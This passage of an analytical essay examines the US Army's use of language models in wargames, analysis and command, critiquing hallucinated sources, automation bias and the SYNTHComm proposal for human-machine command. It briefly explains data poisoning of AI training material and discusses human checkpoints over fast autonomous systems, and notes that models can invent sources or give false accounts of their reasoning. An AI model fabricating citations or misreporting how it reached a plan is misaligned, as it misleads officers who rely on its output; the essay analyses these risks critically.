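Later in 2025, Barry and Wilcox wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that testing by some of the Army's toughest wargamers "has validated its use". If they meant the day at TRADOC, that claim is too strong. Two experienced players found the game fun and useful, but one of them noticed that it did not follow its own odds. In the same article, Barry and Wilcox call the technique a "simulacrum" of symbolic AI and sensibly urge the Army to invest in "the real thing".

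### GenWar and Snow Globe

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a university laboratory in Maryland that does military research, has a system called GenWar Sim that connects a language model to AFSIM, a government-owned simulation that calculates the results of military actions from physics-based models. Analysts normally have to write code to tell AFSIM how each ship or aircraft should behave. APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* described a first test in which a language model did that job instead. The test scenario had two friendly players and one enemy, any of whom could be a human or a model. The team could get a new scenario running in under two weeks.

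In GenWar Sim, a player writes something like "I'd like to attack here", and the language model translates it into database entries. Ordinary code reads the entries and runs the simulation, and the model translates the results back into plain language. The whole process takes about a minute, according to AFCEA's *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*. Traditional modelling studies can take months but are much more detailed, and APL doesn't intend GenWar Sim to replace them. In a Defense News article carried by Military Times, Kevin Mather, who leads the GenWar Lab, said the system gives "70% to 80% solutions" that speed up human learning.

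In this design, the language model doesn't decide who wins, so it can't misread the dice, but it can still mistranslate an order. If a player tells ships to wait east of an island and the model enters a position to the west, AFSIM will simulate the ships in the wrong place. In APL's concept demonstration, players confirm their orders before the simulation runs, which gives them a chance to catch such errors. APL's accounts don't include an error rate for these translations.

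Language models have a bigger role in GenWar TTX, the laboratory's tool for discussion-based exercises, where they act as advisers and enemy leaders. Its developers hope to run hundreds of games within days and look for patterns in the results, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2025). But those patterns may reflect the model's tendencies. If one model plays every leader and tends to negotiate, negotiation will be common across the games, whatever the real leaders would do.

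Researchers have seen this tendency in Snow Globe, a wargaming system built by In-Q-Tel, the government-linked investor whose leaders appeared on the podcast in June 2025. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), an article in the CIA's journal, reports that in a trial game Mistral 7B, a small open model, often leaned towards diplomacy even when its assigned character should not have. The larger GPT-3.5 did so less. Better models may reduce the problem, but a model that stays in character does not necessarily imitate a particular foreign leader well. Mather called accurate imitation the "much harder question".

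How well models play is easier to measure, at least in games with fixed rules. In one scenario of *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a wargame test for language models, an AI agent won every game against the blue demonstration opponent and none against the red one. Such lopsided results are a reason not to read much into Boyer and Kilgore's two victories. Strategy and diplomacy are harder to score. Benjamin Jensen, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Defense News that nobody had tested most of the common models enough on "strategy and statecraft". The U.S. Naval War College (2026) hosted the first conference on AI in analytical wargaming only that September.

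Brennan and colleagues also published survey results, which are rare in this field. In April 2025, six people played a geopolitical crisis game with AI assistants that ran on GPT-4o. Each chose an assistant with a set character, such as "Pacifist" or "Aggressor". Respondents rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Some players probably didn't answer, since three-quarters of six isn't a whole number and all the published figures would fit four respondents.

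Every respondent agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate", but only one player, who had much more experience with AI than the others, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. The game also gave its countries fictional names, so players couldn't independently check many of the answers. The survey is therefore poor evidence that the answers were right, though it is decent evidence that people liked and used the assistants.

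Brennan and colleagues call hallucination "a benefit" in wargames because the model has to invent events that nobody planned. That makes sense for a coup in a made-up country, but in a game like Flashpoint, which is meant to teach officers about a possible war over Taiwan, an invented missile range could give them a false idea of what China can hit.

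## Warnings about false answers, enemy use and overreliance

### ChatGPT as an expert on war

False ideas about an enemy's weapons are more dangerous outside a game, where people don't expect the answers to be fiction. In May 2023 the Mad Scientist staff interviewed ChatGPT, which they named "Chatty Cathy", much as they would any other guest. They typed in questions about future warfare and technology trends, including several from the initiative's online community. They ran the answers through a voice generator, which produced a "not-quite Received Pronunciation British accent", according to The Convergence.

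The staff opened the episode notes with an answer predicting that AI, robotics and cyberwarfare could together create weapons "that can make decisions in real time". Very little of this can be checked, because it includes no date, country or weapon, and the word "could" makes it almost impossible to prove wrong. It also partly described weapons that already existed. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire without a person choosing the target. Phalanx follows fixed rules, so some people wouldn't call it autonomous, but the answer doesn't make that distinction.

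The answer also includes the word "convergence", the name of the podcast. Chatbots tend to repeat the wording of a question, so if the staff asked about convergence, the answer partly repeated their own idea.

When the staff asked ChatGPT for a self-portrait, it suggested a glowing orb or a network of nodes and circuits, which are stock images of AI. It also described its true nature as "purely textual and conceptual". That is wrong. ChatGPT runs on chips in data centres, so a headquarters that loses its network connection also loses access to the chatbot.

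Even a much better answer wouldn't count as independent expert evidence. ChatGPT's information about war came from people's writing, possibly including the more than 400 posts already on the Mad Scientist blog. If its answer matches the blog, both may be based on the same articles. Asking it the same question ten times doesn't add independent opinions, because all ten answers come from one model. A human expert may know something unpublished, such as how a unit performed in an exercise, and may have a record of past forecasts that others can compare with events.

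Models can also learn people's mistakes. In their introduction to the interview, the staff repeated a mistaken illustration from TechCrunch of how much data the world created or copied in 2022. Storing those 97 zettabytes would supposedly mean stacking one-terabyte disks "27 million times", enough for 15 round trips to the Moon. That much data would fill 97 billion such disks, and a stack of 27 million, at about 2.5 centimetres each, would be less than 700 kilometres high. A model trained on enough copies of the comparison may well repeat it.

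OpenAI has replaced the 2023 model several times, so the interview is poor evidence about today's chatbots.

### Invented sources and guessed travel times

Two years later, the staff were still getting false answers. In The Convergence's *Do Androids Dream of Electric War* (2025), a host complained that ChatGPT and the Army's own CamoGPT were often wrong and "very confident" about their mistakes. The staff had repeatedly asked for an analysis with sources, clicked on the sources and found they didn't exist. The host gave no error rate.

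In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, for which journalists assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent of the answers and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20 percent. Newer models have since come out, and news questions differ from military ones, so an analyst in late 2026 can't assume the same rates.

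An invented source does the most damage when its citation is dropped but the claim it supported is kept. Suppose an analyst reads in a chatbot's answer that an enemy brigade has forty tanks left, with a citation to a report that doesn't exist. The analyst puts the number in a summary and leaves out the citation to save space. An operations officer then plans an attack against forty tanks, with no way to see that the number came from a chatbot.

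The guest on that 2025 episode was Mark Bailey, who chairs the department of cyber intelligence and data science at the National Intelligence University. Bailey's main safeguard was knowledge of the subject, since a calculator is no use to someone who knows nothing about arithmetic. Such knowledge would help with the forty tanks only if the analyst already knew roughly how strong the brigade was. But checking whether a report exists takes no expertise, so a headquarters could require everyone to do it.

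Bailey also advised the military to start with low-risk uses, such as helping analysts go through large amounts of data. But the risk depends on how people use the output, and the tank count started as that kind of help. A safer example is the abstract of Wilcox and Pfaff's article urging the Army to be cautious about generative AI. Gemini wrote the abstract, and one of the two men lightly edited it. They knew what the article said, and a mistake would have caused little harm.

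The same article describes a more serious failure. In May 2025, wargamers at the Army War College used the planning system Donovan in a week-long secret-level game. Donovan couldn't do calculations, so a planner who asked it for a movement time would get a guess based on its data. One remedy is to have the model pass the distance and speed to ordinary code, which does the arithmetic.

Wilcox and Pfaff call such wargames a "stress test". In Donovan's case, the wargamers found the fault before a real headquarters depended on the system. But the programme that paid for Donovan's licences couldn't fund further development, so it didn't improve.

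Thom Hawkins, Erin Zaroukian and Adrienne Raglin, who work on AI for the Army, wrote about a related problem for the Modern War Institute. At an Army workshop on AI-generated plans, an officer worried about recommending a plan to a commander without being able to explain why. A language model will readily give an explanation, but Hawkins and colleagues warned that this "could be another hallucination".

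They wrote about two years after ChatGPT came out, and their doubts about whether language models can reason at all are now out of date. Their warning about explanations still matters, because a model can produce a good plan and give a false account of how it reached that plan. An officer can partly get around this by treating the explanation as an argument and checking its claims. If the model recommends the northern route because its bridge can carry tanks, the officer can look up the bridge's load limit. Whether the model chose the route for that reason matters less, unless the officer wants to predict its next choice.

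Hawkins and colleagues listed three options for the Army: field the technology and trust soldiers' discretion, bar it until it is reliable enough, or teach users its limits. They favoured pairing people with AI, drawing on all three options. The Army has since put chatbots into wide use, so barring them makes sense only for particular tasks.

### What adversaries might do with AI

The staff often justify their interest in AI by pointing to Russia and China. Most of their claims about these countries cover more than language models, and several are forecasts.

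| Claim | Technology | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The leader in AI will rule the world (Putin, 2017) | AI in general | A speech |
| China's forces must pursue "intelligentization" (Xi, October 2022) | AI in general | A speech |
| Deepfakes are becoming harder to recognise | Generative AI, but mostly not LLMs | Bailey's observation, without a named case |
| AI agents may spread propaganda for China's government | Probably LLMs | Bailey's forecast |
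| Enemies could tamper with the data behind AI systems | AI in general | The staff's warning |

Intelligentization is China's term for using AI's speed and processing power in military planning, command and decision support. Xi Jinping wanted the People's Liberation Army to pursue it at the same time as mechanisation and "informatization", the adoption of digital networks. Both speeches came before ChatGPT. They are good evidence that the two leaders consider AI important, but not that either army had a working system, let alone a language model that helped its commanders.

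The staff also wrote in 2025 that adversaries were "racing ahead" with military AI, free of American ethical concerns. Bailey was more careful and suggested that Americans and people in other countries may each miss risks that the other recognises. Bailey also worried that competition would push every side towards systems that none can fully control.

Evidence that propagandists use language models comes from outside the blog. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down covert influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models for tasks such as writing and translating comments and articles. OpenAI did not think the models had noticeably increased the operations' audience. Language models make it easier to produce posts, but an operation still has to get people to read and believe them.

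Bailey hoped for an international agreement on military AI, similar to nuclear treaties, but was "a little pessimistic" about getting one. AI is harder to control than uranium because anyone with enough money can rent computers and train a model. Bailey suggested controlling certain chips or large data centres. That might slow work on the most powerful systems, but it would do little to stop propaganda, because a small model that anyone can download is good enough to write comments.

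The warning about tampering comes from the staff's introduction to a September 2023 post by Colonel Derek Baird, then a student at the Army War College. In "data poisoning", an attacker alters the material an AI system learns from so that its users get false or slanted answers. The staff called for "resiliency" in AI systems but didn't explain what that would involve. For a document library like the one Van Roo proposed, it could mean limiting who can change the files and keeping clean copies for comparison. A commercial model is harder to protect because much of its training text comes from websites the Army doesn't control.

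### Trust without checking

Poisoned data does more harm if soldiers accept an AI system's output. Baird judged it "likely (55-70%)" that Generation Z would trust AI more than past generations had, according to an extract in *The U.S. Army's Mad Scientist Lab Looks At The Issue Of Trust* (2023), a repost on another blog. The forecast was part of a four-month student project on how intelligence analysts aged 18 to 22 use information. Baird reasoned that people who grew up with digital technology readily make new tools part of daily life.

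A Google study, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, found nearly the opposite. Participants aged 18 to 26 rated a language model as less trustworthy and less accurate than older participants did. The study compared four generations, using a model that answered in text alone or with speech as well, and that called itself either "I" or "the system". Baird was writing about AI in general and the years up to 2040, so the study doesn't refute the forecast, but it's a good reason not to assume that young soldiers are more gullible than older ones.

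Lower trust did not always lead to more checking. Baby Boomers, aged 58 to 78, were more likely to verify answers about medication, even though the youngest group trusted the model less. Someone can distrust a chatbot and still use its answer because checking takes too long. Surveying soldiers about whether they trust AI would therefore miss much of the problem. A better test would be to plant errors in the answers and count how many the soldiers catch.

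This matters more as use grows. A poster at the Pentagon in the style of Uncle Sam reads "I want YOU to use AI", as described by Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*. Suppose each of GenAI.mil's 1.5 million daily users gets one answer a day, one answer in a hundred contains a serious error, and users catch nine errors in ten. That would still leave 1,500 unnoticed errors every day. (The error rates are invented.)

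Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders develop intuition through practice and gradually lose it when they defer to a machine, a habit known as automation bias. They also warn of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which people who use the same models lose the variety of views that would help them notice what the models miss. For example, if every headquarters drafts its assessment with the same chatbot, a commander may mistake five similar assessments for independent ones.

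Officers could lose practice in planning, for example. Wilcox and Pfaff quote Dwight Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. A staff that works out its own plan learns which roads are poor and which units are short of fuel, and it needs that knowledge when the plan fails. Checking a model's plan may catch its errors but teach the staff much less.

In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) argues more broadly that AI-enabled command systems "redistribute cognition" between people and machines as well as speeding up the work. Machines do more of the sorting and also suggest possible explanations for what they find. An officer who reviews those suggestions may pick the best one on the list and never think of the one that is missing. Having officers write down their own explanation first and then compare it with the machine's would help more than telling them to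 check the output more carefully, which won't solve the problem.

### Cognitive compression and SYNTHComm

Van Roo wanted generative AI to speed up the OODA loop. James Giordano and Elise Annett, who study disruptive technology at the National Defense University, are concerned that AI could speed it up too much. In the October 2026 essay that Chauhan posted for them, they define "cognitive compression" as shortening the time between sensing and acting in a way that makes meaningful human intervention harder. The pressure to shorten that time comes from enemies that use AI and may act faster than people can respond.

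Faster machines can also leave people more time to decide. Suppose a crew detects a drone 40 seconds before it will hit. If identifying it takes 25 seconds, an officer has 15 seconds to decide whether to fire. Software that identifies it in one second leaves the officer 39. The officer loses that extra time if the drone flies faster, if fifty drones arrive together, or if the command chooses to fire as soon as the software has identified a target. Giordano and Annett's argument is therefore strongest for air defence and similar fights. A staff using a language model to plan next week's operation usually has time to check the model's output, so the enemy's speed is seldom a good reason to skip the check.

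*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published in April, proposes a version of Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm, in which people and AI share the work of command. Its measures include compulsory human checkpoints when escalation passes a set threshold, outputs that people can understand, and logs that investigators can audit. Commanders would allow more or less autonomy depending on the mission and the risk.

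Their more ambitious account, *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, May 2026), argues that human approval of the final strike comes too late, because software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Requiring approval at every earlier step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. They would instead build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as constraints and priorities that shape everything it does.

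They express this with a formula borrowed from signal processing. A(ƒ) represents the system's behaviour at each frequency ƒ. Low frequencies stand for things that change slowly, such as the purpose of the mission, and high frequencies for quick reactions to local events. A weighting function W(ƒ) strengthens or weakens each part, and the result S(ƒ) is what the system actually does. The simplest reading is multiplication:

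S(ƒ) = W(ƒ) × A(ƒ)

If a quick reaction has a strength of 8 and a weight of 0.25, its strength in the final behaviour is 2. The weighting works like a stereo equaliser, which can turn down the treble without changing the bass.

It is hard to see how an engineer would build this, because Annett and Giordano don't explain how to measure the frequency or strength of a decision, and they use S(ƒ) inconsistently. In the text it means the system's final behaviour, but in the diagram's caption it means "supervisory constraints". A weight is also a poor way to express a prohibition. A ban on firing at a hospital has to hold completely, for both quick reactions and slow plans, so reducing the strength of an unlawful attack isn't enough. Their proposal includes "structured constraints", which could be absolute rules, but the formula has no separate term for them.

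They also plan to use fuzzy logic, a mathematical method that allows degrees between true and false, to share authority between people and machines. That could work for deciding how closely an operator should watch a drone, but a strike is different because a system with 70 percent of the authority to fire must still either fire or hold fire.

The April and May versions are in tension on the most difficult question, which is whether a machine should wait for a person. Checkpoints require that wait, and the May article argues for avoiding it. *Losing the Loop* addresses this by giving people a deeper role in high-risk situations and machines more freedom in urgent ones, but the hardest cases are both high-risk and urgent. If an air defence system has four seconds to decide whether an approaching object is a missile or an airliner, the first rule calls for a person and the second for the machine.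 Annett and Giordano don't explain which rule takes priority.

There is precedent for moving the commander's decision earlier, since commanders already issue rules of engagement before a battle and remain responsible for them. But those rules go to soldiers, who can recognise a situation the commander didn't foresee and hold back or ask. The Army's version of this, mission command, depends on subordinates who understand an order's purpose well enough to depart from its wording. Software with the commander's intent built in may handle the situations its designers tested well and still fail in a new one. Using a language model to translate that intent into constraints would add another source of errors, although people would have time to check the translation before the fighting started.

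SYNTHComm also makes it harder to say who is accountable. The staff write in their introduction to the October essay that moral accountability will remain "firmly in human hands". Annett, in *Decision Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military*, insists that faster fighting does not reduce human responsibility. Both are claims about what ought to happen. Under SYNTHComm, a commander might choose the settings, a contractor might write the code that interprets them, and a testing office might approve the result. If the system then shoots down an airliner, each can blame the others. *Losing the Loop* itself lists "diffusion of responsibility" as a risk when people exercise authority mainly through design and authorisation, which is the arrangement the May article recommends.

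The proposal therefore mostly restates the tension between speed and accountability, though it places the decision at a point where people have time to think. To resolve more of that tension, the Army would need a rule naming the person accountable for each setting. It would also need tests in which evaluators give the software and its commander the same unfamiliar situations separately and count how often their choices differ.
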